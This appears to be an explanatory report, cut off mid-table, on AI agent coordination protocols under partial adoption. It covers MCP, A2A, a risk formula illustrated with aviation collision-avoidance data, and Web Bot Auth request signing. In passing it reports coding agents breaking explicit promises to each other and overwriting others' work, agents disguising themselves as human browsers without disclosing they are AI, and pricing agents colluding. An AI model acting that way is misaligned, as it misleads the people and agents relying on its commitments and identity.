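# Coordination protocols for AI agents when only some participants adopt them

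## What coordination protocols do and who has to adopt them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as browsing, buying or editing files, with little step-by-step direction. As more people and companies run agents, they increasingly interact with one another on websites, in markets and in shared software. A coordination protocol is a shared set of messages and rules that independent agents use to identify themselves, announce intentions or resolve conflicts. Several protocols exist and researchers have proposed more, but only some agents use them. How much a protocol helps an agent often depends on whether the other agents it encounters use it too.

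*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a proposal for one such protocol, describes a typical encounter between agents. Alice and Bob are engineers on the same team, and each runs a coding agent with full rights to edit the team's shared code repository. Alice's agent starts fixing a bug in how the software checks whether a login token has expired, which means changing two files. At the same time, Bob's agent starts removing duplication from the login code, which means changing those two files and a third. Neither agent reports to the other, and neither engineer has authority over the other's agent. The best likely outcome is a merge conflict, in which the version-control software detects the clash and refuses to combine the edits until someone resolves it. A worse outcome is that one agent overwrites the other's work and nobody notices. The worst is a merged program that looks plausible but is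 wrong, for instance because Alice's fix is now in a function that Bob's tidied code no longer calls.

Experiments suggest that two agents working without coordination often fail even when both are competent. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built 155 pairs of programming tasks in which a solution satisfying both tasks always exists. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the pairs. When the two tasks called for incompatible edits to the same code, a single agent given both tasks satisfied both 62% of the time. Two agents working in parallel, each with one task and no knowledge of the other, did so 16% of the time. When the two changes only had to agree on an interface, the single agent succeeded 86% of the time and the parallel agents 57%. In 58% of the parallel failures on incompatible edits, each agent's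 change passed its own tests, but no way of combining the two changes passed the joint tests.

Mediratta and colleagues picked pairs that need coordination, so their figures measure how bad a clash is but not how often one happens. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes awaiting approval) that coding agents had submitted to 2,807 repositories on GitHub, the largest host of shared code. In 40.2% of the repositories, at least two were open at once. When Xu and colleagues replayed the merging of 716 such pairs, 19.8% of the pairs from a single product clashed, against 41.7% of the pairs from two different products. This is weak evidence that agents from different companies clash more often. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) compared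 the two kinds of pair within the same 60 repositories and found 28.3% against 43.3%, a gap that chance could explain (p = 0.078). Xu and colleagues also sorted agents by product, not by whom they work for, and counted only clashes in the text of the code, which leaves out merges that look plausible but are wrong.

### Principals, operators and participants

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Qian and colleagues call a meeting multi-principal when two or more independent principals each have an agent in it and none of them has authority over the others' agents. This lack of authority over other principals' agents matters most, because a company that runs fifty agents of its own can put a planner above them and refer any dispute to someone who can settle it. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) makes the same distinction between closed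 systems, which work under one control plane, and open ones, where agents from many developers meet. Coordination protocols matter mainly in open systems, where nobody has the authority to settle disputes by default.

An operator is the company or person that runs an agent and decides which protocols it uses. The operator is often not the principal. When someone tells a hosted assistant to book a flight, that person is the principal and the firm hosting the assistant is the operator. The principal may not know which protocols the assistant follows.

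A participant is an agent that follows a given protocol, and a non-participant is one that does not. An agent can be a participant in one protocol and not in another. For example, it may identify itself to every website it visits but never announce its edits. The adoption share, *p*, is the fraction of agents that are participants, weighted by how often they meet others, so it can differ greatly from a head count. If a repository has ten agents, two with 40 encounters a day each and eight with 5 each, and only the busy two adopt a protocol, the head count gives 20%. But those two account for 80 of the 120 encounters when every agent's encounters are added up, so *p* is two thirds.

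### Identification, intent signalling and conflict resolution

Coordination protocols do three separable jobs, and many do only one of them.

Identification means establishing which agent is acting and who is responsible for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats these separately. An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running instance of an agent, to which a developer can attach information such as safety certificates. Identity binding means authenticating a legal person, human or corporate, and linking that person to the agent or its actions. The link need not be public. Chan and colleagues compare it to a car's licence plate, which ties the car to a driver through a registry, and they suggest that a trusted intermediary might hold the name and release it only when someone needs redress. Aircraft transponders, which are radios that answer radar with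 an identity code, serve a related purpose.

Intent signalling means that an agent tells others what it will do next, early enough for them to change their own plans. Before its first edit in the repository, Alice's agent would send a message naming the two files it is about to change. Signalling can help a lot when everyone checks the same log. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, gave coding agents a shared log for claiming work, and the share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to zero.

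Even after a perfect announcement, agents need a conflict-resolution rule to decide who gives way. According to Qian and colleagues, because Alice and Bob have no common superior, that rule can come only from an agreement between the two principals, a policy both accepted beforehand, or an arbiter both recognise. The crudest rule is to take turns. When Mediratta and colleagues let the second agent start only after the first had finished, joint success on the incompatible edits rose from 16% to 54%, and the agents used about the same amount of computation. But turn-taking scales badly, because with a hundred agents in one repository, an agent might have to wait for ninety-nine others.

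How much these jobs can achieve depends on why the agents are failing. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures among agents into three kinds:

- miscoordination, where agents with the same objective fail to fit their actions together;
- conflict, where agents with partly different objectives end up with an outcome that another choice could have improved for at least one of them at no cost to the rest;
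- collusion, where agents cooperate and should not, as when pricing agents keep prices high.

They add seven risk factors that can contribute to any of these: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security.

Miscoordination is the easiest of the three for a protocol to fix, but competence alone does not prevent it. In one of the report's experiments, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5 as drivers, one on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of pulling left. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for unspecialised models. GPT-3.5 is a very old model, but stronger models trained just as firmly on different conventions could fail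 in the same way, because each driver followed a good rule that conflicted with the other's.

Hammond and colleagues point out that when agents' interests coincide, one can announce its move and the rest can follow, since nobody gains by lying. Alice and Bob are close to this case because both want a working program. Two agents bidding for the last hotel room have conflicting interests, so an announcement may be a bluff. Identification then matters more, because an agent that nobody can trace risks little by lying. A channel that helps agents avoid collisions could also help sellers' agents collude to fix a price.

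### Where MCP and A2A stop

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), one of two protocols already very widely used among agents, connects an AI application to servers that offer it tools, data and prompts, so that an agent can, for example, query a company's stock database. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that downloads of MCP's development kits have passed 400 million a month. MCP governs the link between an agent and a tool, but it has no rule for what happens when two agents call the same tool at the same time with contradictory orders.

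The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers communication between agents. Google launched it in April 2025, its first stable version followed in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, summarises the protocol as four objects. An agent card is a file that describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as "working" or "completed". The two agents exchange messages, and an artifact is whatever the task produces. By design, the agent that hands over the task sees only these objects, not the other agent's tools, memory or internal plan.

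The foundation describes A2A as working across organisational boundaries, and the example in Jones and Blount's *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (2026) is a restaurant's agent ordering ingredients from suppliers' agents, which plainly serve other principals. Qian and colleagues' claim that both protocols assume a single principal who owns and trusts every agent involved therefore goes too far for A2A. A narrower version of their complaint holds, because A2A structures requests: one agent asks, another accepts or refuses, and both follow the task until it ends. Alice's agent has asked Bob's agent for nothing, so they share no task and exchange no message that could reveal the overlap, and A2A keeps hidden the plan that would reveal it. Qian and colleagues designed MPAC for this gap, with agents announcing their intent before making any change. Developers could also add such rules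 to A2A as an extension, though Jones and Blount note that when an extension is compulsory, both sides must understand it before they can interact.

Identification is unsettled too. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compared the competing protocols by downloads and programming activity in November 2026. Tool access and communication had largely converged on MCP and A2A, while identity and delegation still had many rival schemes, and none had won out. The most downloaded of these, Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, lets a website identify the agent making a request, but not the person it acts for or what that person authorised. Edwards was writing for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which promotes a competing approach, but the distinction matters because a website that knows which agent damaged it may still not know whom to sue.

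### Who has to adopt

At least three parties have to adopt a coordination protocol. The developer has to build it into the agent. The operator has to switch it on and keep it on, which may mean managing cryptographic keys or accepting slower work. The counterpart, whether a website or another agent, has to check what it receives and change its behavior as a result. Some designs also need a fourth party. MPAC, for example, relies on a coordinator that registers the agents and puts their changes in order, and somebody has to run that coordinator.

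Suppose developers have built a protocol into 80% of agents, operators have switched it on in half of those, and 60% of counterparts act on it. If the three are independent, the protocol works in 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 24% of encounters, even though 80% of agents support it. Even when both agents have adopted a protocol, version handling can stop them from communicating. Under A2A's current rules, Ghumare explains, a request without a version label counts as version 0.3, and an agent that offers only version 1.0 rejects it with an error.

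Chan and colleagues use the term agent infrastructure for technical systems and shared protocols, outside the agents, that shape how agents interact with the world. They give it three functions: attributing actions to agents and people, shaping interactions, and detecting and repairing harm. Their proposals differ in how many parties must adopt them. A communication protocol between agents is useful only if both parties can use it, and an agent ID only if others can recognise it. An oversight layer, which lets a person stop an agent's action before it takes effect, and a rollback mechanism, which undoes mistakes, both help their owner even if no one else adopts them. Coordination protocols differ in the same way. A two-sided protocol protects only when both agents that meet are participants, while a one-sided protocol gives some protection when only one of them is.

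Messages help only if the other agent reads them, which is the easiest requirement to overlook because a log full of sent messages looks like coordination. Mediratta and colleagues gave their parallel agents a message channel and found that about a third of the messages were never read. Only 21–23% were read before the recipient's first edit, since agents mostly checked for messages at the start and end of a turn. Joint success on the incompatible edits was 20% to 32%, depending on the form of the channel, compared with 16% for agents with no channel and no knowledge of each other.

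Agents can also fail to coordinate when they receive every message. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test of coding agents, inserted each message directly into the recipient's next prompt. This reduced merge conflicts but did not make the agents' combined code work more often. Agents broke explicit promises and overwrote each other's changes, believing that the two versions would merge cleanly. The test used older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and agents in the later study by Mediratta and colleagues often did try to keep their commitments. When that study also showed each agent the other's task, runs in which the agents settled who would give way by naming one owner for the contested code succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest, though the pairs that chose an owner may also have had easier tasks.

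## How much safety a protocol gives at each level of adoption

How much harm a protocol prevents depends on how many agents follow it and on what happens when a participant meets a non-participant. Suppose agents meet in random pairs, so that participants and non-participants are equally likely to meet a participant. If a share *p* of agents follow the protocol, both agents follow it in *p*² of meetings, only one does in 2*p*(1 − *p*), and neither does in (1 − *p*)². At *p* = 0.5, those shares are a quarter, a half and a quarter.

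The risk ratio is the chance of a collision or other harm with the protocol in use, divided by the chance without it. A ratio of 0 means that the protocol prevents every collision, and a ratio of 1 means that it does nothing. Call the ratio *r*₁ when one of the two agents participates and *r*₂ when both do. When neither does, the ratio is 1. Weighting each ratio by how often that kind of meeting happens gives the relative risk for the whole population:

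*R* = (1 − *p*)² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*r*₁ + *p*²*r*₂

A two-sided protocol has no effect when only one of the two agents uses it, so *r*₁ = 1 and the formula simplifies to *R* = 1 − *p*²(1 − *r*₂). For any protocol, *R* is at least (1 − *p*)², because a protocol can't help when neither agent uses it.

### Worked numbers from aviation

Aviation has unusually good estimates of both ratios. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio and tells the pilot to climb or descend when a collision looks imminent. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, requires equivalent systems to reach a risk ratio of 0.18 against an intruding aircraft without such a system and 0.04 against one with it (Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022, *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of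 Speed Change Advisories as Aircraft Collision Avoidance Maneuvers*). Engineers check these targets in simulation by counting near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

The table shows the formula's results for the ICAO targets. The last column keeps *r*₂ = 0.04 but sets *r*₁ = 1, as in a two-sided protocol.

| Adoption share *p* | Neither participates | One participates | Both participate | Relative risk, one-sided | Relative risk, two-sided |
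|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 56% | 38% | 6% | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| 0.75 | 6% | 38% | 56% | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 18% | 81% | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The two protocols reduce risk equally once everyone has adopted them, but the one-sided protocol achieves more of that reduction early in adoption. It halves the risk at an adoption share of 36%, while the two-sided protocol needs 72%. The first tenth of agents to join removes 16% of the original risk under the one-sided protocol and 1% under the two-sided protocol. The last tenth removes about 3% and 18%, respectively.

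TCAS does better than the ICAO targets. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives modelled estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of collision about 8-fold when one aircraft has it and about 62-fold when both have it and both pilots respond. These estimates closely match *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009), which simulated 500,000 encounters generated from a statistical model of nine months of American radar data. It found risk ratios of 12.29% against an unequipped intruder and 1.59% when both aircraft responded, which make *R* 0.83 at *p* = 0.1, 0.32 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.045 at *p* = 0.9. At full adoption, TCAS leaves less than half the risk that the targets allow. At half adoption the gap is small (0.32 against 0.35) because most of the remaining risk comes from encounters in which neither aircraft has TCAS.

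So at intermediate levels of adoption, recruiting more participants often improves safety more than improving the technology does. In 2022, ICAO adopted standards for ACAS X, a successor to TCAS. According to ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022), simulations suggest that ACAS X would reduce near mid-air collisions by about 20% compared with TCAS. Reducing both target ratios by 20% lowers *R* at *p* = 0.5 from 0.35 to 0.33. Keeping the old ratios and raising *p* to 0.55 lowers it to 0.30.

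Until two thirds of agents participate, mixed meetings outnumber meetings between two participants, so reducing *r*₁ helps more than reducing *r*₂ by the same amount. In simulations in the *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, the gain over TCAS was 16–24% when pilots followed their instructions and about 47% when one pilot did not. A protocol designer who expects slow adoption should look for improvements that help when only one agent follows the protocol.

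### Checking the formula against pilots who ignore the system

A simulation for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, allows a rough test of the formula. In *Final report on the safety of ACAS II in the European RVSM environment*, Raynaud and Arino (2006) studied traffic between about 29,000 and 41,000 feet and assumed that every civil aircraft had TCAS. Some pilots ignored its instructions, so the adoption rate here is the share of pilots who followed them. The risk ratio was 0.3% when both pilots responded and 4.4% when only one did.

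Recorded flight data suggested that about 90% of pilots respond. At that rate, the formula gives 2.0% and the full simulation gave 1.7%. With 80% responding, the formula gives 5.6% and the simulation gave 4.9%. The results differ partly because the simulated traffic also included some military jets without TCAS, but in both, the risk nearly triples when the share of pilots who ignore the system doubles from 10% to 20%. With 90% responding, both pilots ignore the system in about 1% of encounters between equipped aircraft, but those encounters produced 60% of the remaining near-collisions.

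By the same reasoning, an AI agent counts as a non-participant if its operator has installed a protocol but the agent does not act on the messages. A small increase in the number of such agents can undo much of the benefit of near-universal adoption.

### What an "unequipped" aircraft still has

In these figures, an unequipped intruder is an aircraft with a working transponder but no collision avoidance system. ICAO's *Proposals for the amendment of Annex 10, Volume IV* (2020) defines an intruder as a transponder-equipped aircraft that the system is already tracking. Gliders and ultralights may have no transponder, in which case TCAS cannot detect them or give advice about them. Detecting them takes other sensors, such as radar or cameras on board.

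Suppose 90% of aircraft have TCAS. If the other 10% have transponders, the relative risk under the ICAO targets is 0.07. If the other 10% have no transponders, TCAS gives no protection against them, and the relative risk is 0.22, the same as for a two-sided protocol. TCAS is one-sided only because nearly all the aircraft it meets already use transponders, and so take part in an older and simpler protocol.

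One-sided protection for AI agents also depends on whether the other participants are visible. A coding agent that reads all open pull requests before it edits a file can avoid clashing with agents that don't use its protocol, as long as their work appears in those pull requests. Like the glider, an agent that works on a private copy and publishes nothing until it has finished can't be detected this way.

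Aviation's ratios are also much better than any AI agents have achieved so far. In Mediratta and colleagues' results on incompatible edits, the failure rates give a risk ratio of about 0.55 for turn-taking and 0.81 for their best message channel. Some of those failures were not caused by poor coordination, since a single agent given both tasks often failed too. If turn-taking works only when both agents follow it, a ratio of 0.55 gives a relative risk of 0.89 at 50% adoption and 0.63 at 90%.

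### Agents that mostly meet their own kind

Real agents do not meet at random, because agents built on the same platform tend to work in the same repositories and trade in the same markets. Their operators also often make the same choice about a protocol.

Clustering replaces two mixed meetings with one between participants and one between non-participants. Under the ICAO targets, this makes a one-sided protocol less effective, raising the combined relative risk of the two meetings from 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.36 to 0.04 + 1 = 1.04. It makes a two-sided protocol more effective, lowering the combined risk from 1 + 1 = 2 to 1.04.

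If a fraction *a* of every agent's meetings is with its own kind (adopters with adopters, non-adopters with non-adopters) and the rest are random, the relative risk changes by *a* × *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*r*₁ + *r*₂). At *p* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.5, the relative risk rises from 0.35 to about 0.44 for a one-sided protocol and falls from 0.76 to 0.64 for a two-sided one. When agents meet only their own kind, both are 0.52. The effect matters most for a new two-sided protocol. At 10% adoption, such a protocol removes 1% of the risk if meetings are random and 5% if half of them are within the group. A single repository in which every agent participates gets the full benefit regardless of adoption elsewhere.

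European airspace is clustered in this way. Raynaud and Arino found a risk ratio of 1.7% at the high altitudes where all civil aircraft were equipped, and 19.6% over all altitudes. Adoption explains only part of that gap, because high-altitude traffic mostly flies straight and level and its conflicts are easier to resolve. The high altitudes accounted for 61% of the flight hours in the model but less than 9% of the close encounters. An adoption share weighted by flying time would therefore be much higher than one weighted by encounters.

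### A few operators with most of the traffic

The formula assumes that each agent adopts independently, but operators usually decide for all their agents at once. One decision by a large operator can therefore change *p* more than dozens of decisions by small ones. That change overstates the effect on safety, because a shared protocol adds little when two agents from the same operator meet. The operator can already coordinate them through a planner.

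In a hypothetical example, two large operators have 40% and 30% of the traffic, and thirty small ones have 1% each. The figures here exclude meetings between agents of the same operator, which make up about a quarter of all meetings. If only the largest operator adopts a two-sided protocol, the relative risk stays at 1, because its agents have no outside participants to coordinate with, whereas the basic formula gives 0.85. If both large operators adopt it, the relative risk falls to 0.69. If all thirty small operators adopt it and the large ones refuse, the relative risk is 0.89.

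A one-sided protocol depends less on the two giants reaching agreement. The relative risk is 0.47 when the largest operator adopts alone, 0.43 when all thirty small operators adopt without the giants, and 0.23 when both giants adopt. For a two-sided protocol in a concentrated market, then, the number of adopters is a poor guide to safety, and it is more useful to find out first whether the two or three largest operators can understand each other's messages.

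### Non-participants that are riskier than average

The formula also assumes that all meetings were equally dangerous before anyone adopted the protocol. Meetings with non-participants may be more dangerous than others, because a careless operator may skip both the protocol and the testing, and an attacker has a strong reason to avoid being identified.

Suppose a non-participant makes any meeting it takes part in *h* times as dangerous, so that two of them make it *h*² times as dangerous. The original formula still works if *p* is replaced by an effective share:

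*p*′ = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*h*)

With *h* = 3, a 90% adoption share has the effect of a 75% share. The relative risk roughly doubles, from 0.07 to 0.15 for the one-sided protocol and from 0.22 to 0.46 for the two-sided one. A 50% adoption share has the effect of a 25% share, and the two-sided protocol removes only 6% of the risk.

Selection can also have the opposite effect. Operators whose agents rarely clash with others have the least reason to adopt a protocol. If they are the ones who stay out, *h* is below 1 and partial adoption works better than the basic formula predicts. To tell which effect dominates, we need both the adoption share and incident records that show whether the agents involved were participants.

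Riskier non-participants can also make the protocol less effective. Espindle and colleagues note that TCAS performs worse when the other aircraft is climbing or descending, and Raynaud and Arino describe lower altitudes as having fewer equipped aircraft and more manoeuvring ones. If the agents that stay outside a protocol are also the hardest to predict, *r*₁ will be higher than in tests against ordinary non-participants.

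### Groups in which one non-participant spoils the result

Many encounters involve more than two AI agents. If ten agents edit one program and a single unannounced change can break it, the protocol works only when all ten participate. For a group of *n* agents, the relative risk becomes 1 − *p*ⁿ(1 − *r*₂).

At 90% adoption, with *r*₂ still 0.04, this gives 0.22 for pairs, 0.43 for groups of five and 0.67 for groups of ten. Halving the risk requires 72% adoption in pairs, 88% in groups of five and 94% in groups of ten. At 50% adoption, the risk for a group of five falls by only 3%.

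This is the harshest assumption. The group formula fits when all the agents share one outcome, such as a build that must pass or a shared account that must not be overdrawn. Counting pairs is more accurate when agents claim tasks in a shared log. One agent that never writes to the log may duplicate another agent's work, but the others still avoid duplicating each other's.

Encounters between three or more aircraft are a minor problem because they are rare. Raynaud and Arino estimated a risk ratio of 6% for three-aircraft encounters, compared with 1.7% for pairs at the same altitudes, but expected a three-aircraft encounter only about once in 500,000 flight hours. In a busy repository or market, three or more agents may often meet. If so, two-agent tests will overestimate the safety of any protocol that needs every agent to take part.

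### When partial adoption is worse than none

So far *R* has never risen above 1, because the formula assumes that participants otherwise behave as before. But they may take fewer precautions once they adopt the protocol. An operator whose agents announce their edits might stop running slow integration tests, or let agents write to shared files without re-reading them first, assuming that any conflict would have shown up in the messages.

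If relaxing precautions in this way makes each participant *k* times as dangerous in every meeting, the risk in a mixed meeting becomes *kr*₁ and the risk in a meeting between two participants becomes *k*²*r*₂. In a two-sided protocol *r*₁ is 1, so any relaxation makes mixed meetings more dangerous than before the protocol existed. When few agents participate, nearly all of a participant's meetings are mixed.

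With *r*₂ = 0.04 and *k* = 1.2, the relative risk stays above 1 until about 30% of agents participate, but it never exceeds 1.03. With *k* = 1.5, it peaks at about 1.13 when roughly a quarter of agents participate, and falls below 1 only once the share passes 52%. A one-sided protocol leaves a much larger safety margin. Under the ICAO target of 0.18, participants would have to become more than five times as dangerous before a mixed meeting was riskier than it was before the protocol.

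These values of *k* are illustrative, and there is little direct evidence for any particular value. The aviation simulations run the same encounters with and without TCAS, so they cannot detect whether pilots or controllers became less careful because the system was there. They do show that it is dangerous to rely on a counterpart that only appears to participate. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate on opposite directions. If one pilot ignores the instruction, the other aircraft may be stuck with a manoeuvre chosen on the assumption that both would comply. Raynaud and Arino found that a pilot who left TCAS fully on but ignored its instructions had a 9% higher risk of collision than one who set it to give warnings only. In their main simulation, every near-collision that TCAS itself caused involved one pilot who followed the system and one who flew against it. The 2002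 collision over Überlingen, Germany, was similar in that one crew obeyed an air traffic controller whose instruction contradicted TCAS.

*Studies on the Safety of ACAS II in Europe* (Arino, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) estimated that TCAS cut the risk of collision about threefold across European airspace, even though these induced collisions made up a significant part of the remaining risk. It is unclear whether a false participant, such as an equipped pilot who does not respond, is generally worse to meet than an honest non-participant, such as an unequipped aircraft. In the European high-altitude simulation, the risk ratio was 4.4% against the unresponsive pilot and 2.6% to 4.1% against the unequipped aircraft, depending on how precisely it reported its altitude. Espindle and colleagues found the opposite in American traffic, with 9.61% against the unresponsive pilot and 12.29% against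 the unequipped aircraft.

Aviation authorities guard against over-reliance on TCAS by not counting it when they decide whether airspace is safe. Raynaud and Arino explain that air traffic procedures must meet their safety target without TCAS, so that any protection it provides is extra. European authorities applied this rule when they cut the vertical separation between high-flying aircraft from 2,000 to 1,000 feet in January 2002, as a legal requirement to carry TCAS was taking effect. They left the equipment's benefits out of the risk assessment and, for consistency, also left out the deviations that false alerts cause.

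For AI agents the evidence is weaker still. The overwritten work in CooperBench looks like a result of misplaced trust, but the benchmark did not measure whether a message channel made the agents less careful. Operators could test this fairly easily by placing the same agents among non-participants, with the protocol on and then off, and comparing how often they re-read a file before writing to it or run the joint tests. Until operators have such figures, a sensible default for a new two-sided protocol is to follow the aviation rule and keep the tests, locks and permissions that would be needed if no other agent had adopted it.

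## Identifying an agent to those it meets

On the web, a program normally identifies itself with a User-Agent string, a line of text in each request that names the software. Anyone can put any name there. A site can check the name against a list of network addresses that the operator publishes, but cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers. A dedicated block of addresses is expensive and may have a bad reputation from earlier use. An operator could instead share a password with every site, but this is practical only for a handful of partners. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) gives these problems as the reason for Web Bot Auth, a protocol in which agents sign their web requests cryptographically.

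### How Web Bot Auth works

In this protocol, the operator makes signatures with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check them but cannot make new ones. Suppose an operator at agents.example runs a shopping agent that visits shop.example.

1. The operator generates the key pair. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed address on agents.example.
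2. The agent adds three headers to each request it sends to the shop. The first gives the address of the directory. The second lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the times at which the signature was made and will expire, and a fingerprint of the key. The third is the signature itself.
3. The shop reads the directory's address, fetches the public key and stores a copy, so that it need not fetch the key again for every request.
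4. The shop checks the signature against the key and decides how to treat the request.

When the shop checks the signature, it may find it valid, find it invalid, or be unable to decide, for example because the directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to handle an undecided request as they would have before the protocol existed. They give the same advice for unsigned requests, since people's browsers don't sign requests either and a site can't tell from a missing signature who sent the request.

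The default signature covers, at a minimum, the name of the site and the address of the directory, so anyone who captures a signed request can reuse its signature at the same site until it expires. For example, a signature made to read a product page would also be valid on an order. Agents can prevent this by also signing the request type, the page address and a digest of any data they send, but the draft requires none of these. It recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours.

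Stolen keys are harder to deal with because the protocol has no way to revoke them. The operator can remove a stolen key from its directory, but each site keeps accepting the key until the site's stored copy expires, which takes a day in the draft's sample directory.

Sites also have to look up keys correctly. An attacker could publish a key in its own directory, then sign a request that names agents.example as the sender. A shop that searches its stored keys by fingerprint alone will find the attacker's key, accept the signature and attribute the request to agents.example. The operator of agents.example couldn't detect this, because the shop never consulted that operator's directory. The draft therefore requires sites to store each key with the address it came from.

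### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a given address signed the covered parts of the request. A site can then recognise the same sender next time and limit, allow or block that address as it would a network address today. The address stays the same when the operator changes its keys.

Identifying a sender does not show that it behaves well. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. In *Intent, Not Identity*, Reyzelman (2026) likewise compares the identity layer to knowing who is at the door, which does not settle whether to open it.

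A signature also doesn't show what the user authorised. If an agent orders a $900 television for a user who set a $500 limit, the signature on the order is still valid. The draft leaves delegation to later work. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for machine-readable terms of access, points out that Web Bot Auth still needs a format for stating what a user has delegated, which the working group's charter doesn't cover. A similar problem arises when an agent works through a remote browser and both sign the request. The browser's signature can show that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act.

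The signature may also fail to identify which copy of an agent is acting. An operator can sign for all its users with one key, and the shop then sees the same sender whichever customer's agent it is dealing with. Meunier and Major recommend separate keys for agents that an operator wants sites to tell apart, but this is better suited to distinguishing products than running copies. The agent IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed would identify each running instance. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes standards engineers still working through this distinction in November 2026, including the case of an agent that creates a subagent to do part of its task.

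A signature doesn't prove that an AI model is involved. As *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) observes, an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, just as it can log in with a person's password.

### Who signs and who checks

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it as a working-group document on 1 September 2026. It was the working group's first, according to specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*. Employees of Cloudflare and Google wrote the draft and intend it to become a formal standard. The current version expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new one replaces it. The work appears to be late, since an explainer, *web-bot-auth*, gives 30 April 2026 as the group's deadline for sending its specifications for approval.

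*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the best systematic count of how agents identify themselves, though its data on 30 widely used agents dates from the end of 2025 and is nearly a year old. It found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI for 21 of them. Seven published stable User-Agent strings and network addresses that a site could check. Six used browser-like strings and home or local addresses, which made them look like people browsing. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. But 20 supported the Model Context Protocol, so developers had connected their agents to tools much faster than they had made them identifiable.

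Staufer and colleagues did not test what the agents sent, so these figures cover only what developers have documented, and some of the 21 may disclose more. Thirteen of the 30 were business platforms, which generally leave disclosure to the companies that build agents on them. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

More companies have started signing their requests since then. CHEQ, which sells bot detection, lists OpenAI, Shopify (since May 2026) and Google (since June) as signers. Around 12 October, Meta began signing a small share of the requests from its Muse agent, according to findings by the security company DataDome reported in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026).

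An operator that signs only some of its requests gives up one of the protocol's main benefits. If it signs all of them, a site that checks signatures can treat any unsigned request in the operator's name as fake. This protects the operator from impostors even if no other operator signs. As long as most genuine Muse requests are unsigned, a site can't reject the unsigned ones without turning away real users.

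Nobody seems to have published a count of sites that verify signatures, but a few intermediaries could add many at once. Large sites often use a content delivery network (CDN), a company that receives requests on a site's behalf and filters out unwanted ones. Cloudflare and Akamai both verify signatures on their networks, and Akamai then lets each customer decide whether to allow, delay, challenge or block the agent. The two companies handle requests for 49% of the popular sites in the cloaking study described below. Those sites could easily use the protocol, but the number whose owners act on the result may be much smaller.

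Web Bot Auth needs adoption by both agents and websites, so its reach depends on the share of agent requests that carry a signature and the share of sites that check signatures.

### How sites treat agents that give their names

In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray measured what happens when an agent declares itself without proof, in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*. They expected to study cloaking, which means serving one page to a program and a different one to people, but found that sites far more often refused the agent altogether.

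The researchers started from a list of the 10,000 most popular domains, of which 6,648 returned a web page to the Chrome browser. After they merged domains belonging to the same site and dropped sites that didn't serve Chrome reliably, 4,705 sites remained. They took the home page and up to two other pages from each site. They requested every page under 15 names, including those of AI agents, search engines and another browser. The software, network address and connection settings stayed the same, so only the User-Agent string changed.

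Pages also change on their own as adverts and headlines rotate. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues requested each page as Chrome before and after requesting it under the other names, and a third time at a random point in between as a placebo. They counted a refusal only if all three Chrome requests succeeded, and set their threshold for an altered page so that it would flag the placebo on no more than about 1% of sites. When they planted alterations in their own test pages, the method detected 97% of them.

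| Name given | Sites that refused | Sites that altered the page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (placebo) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
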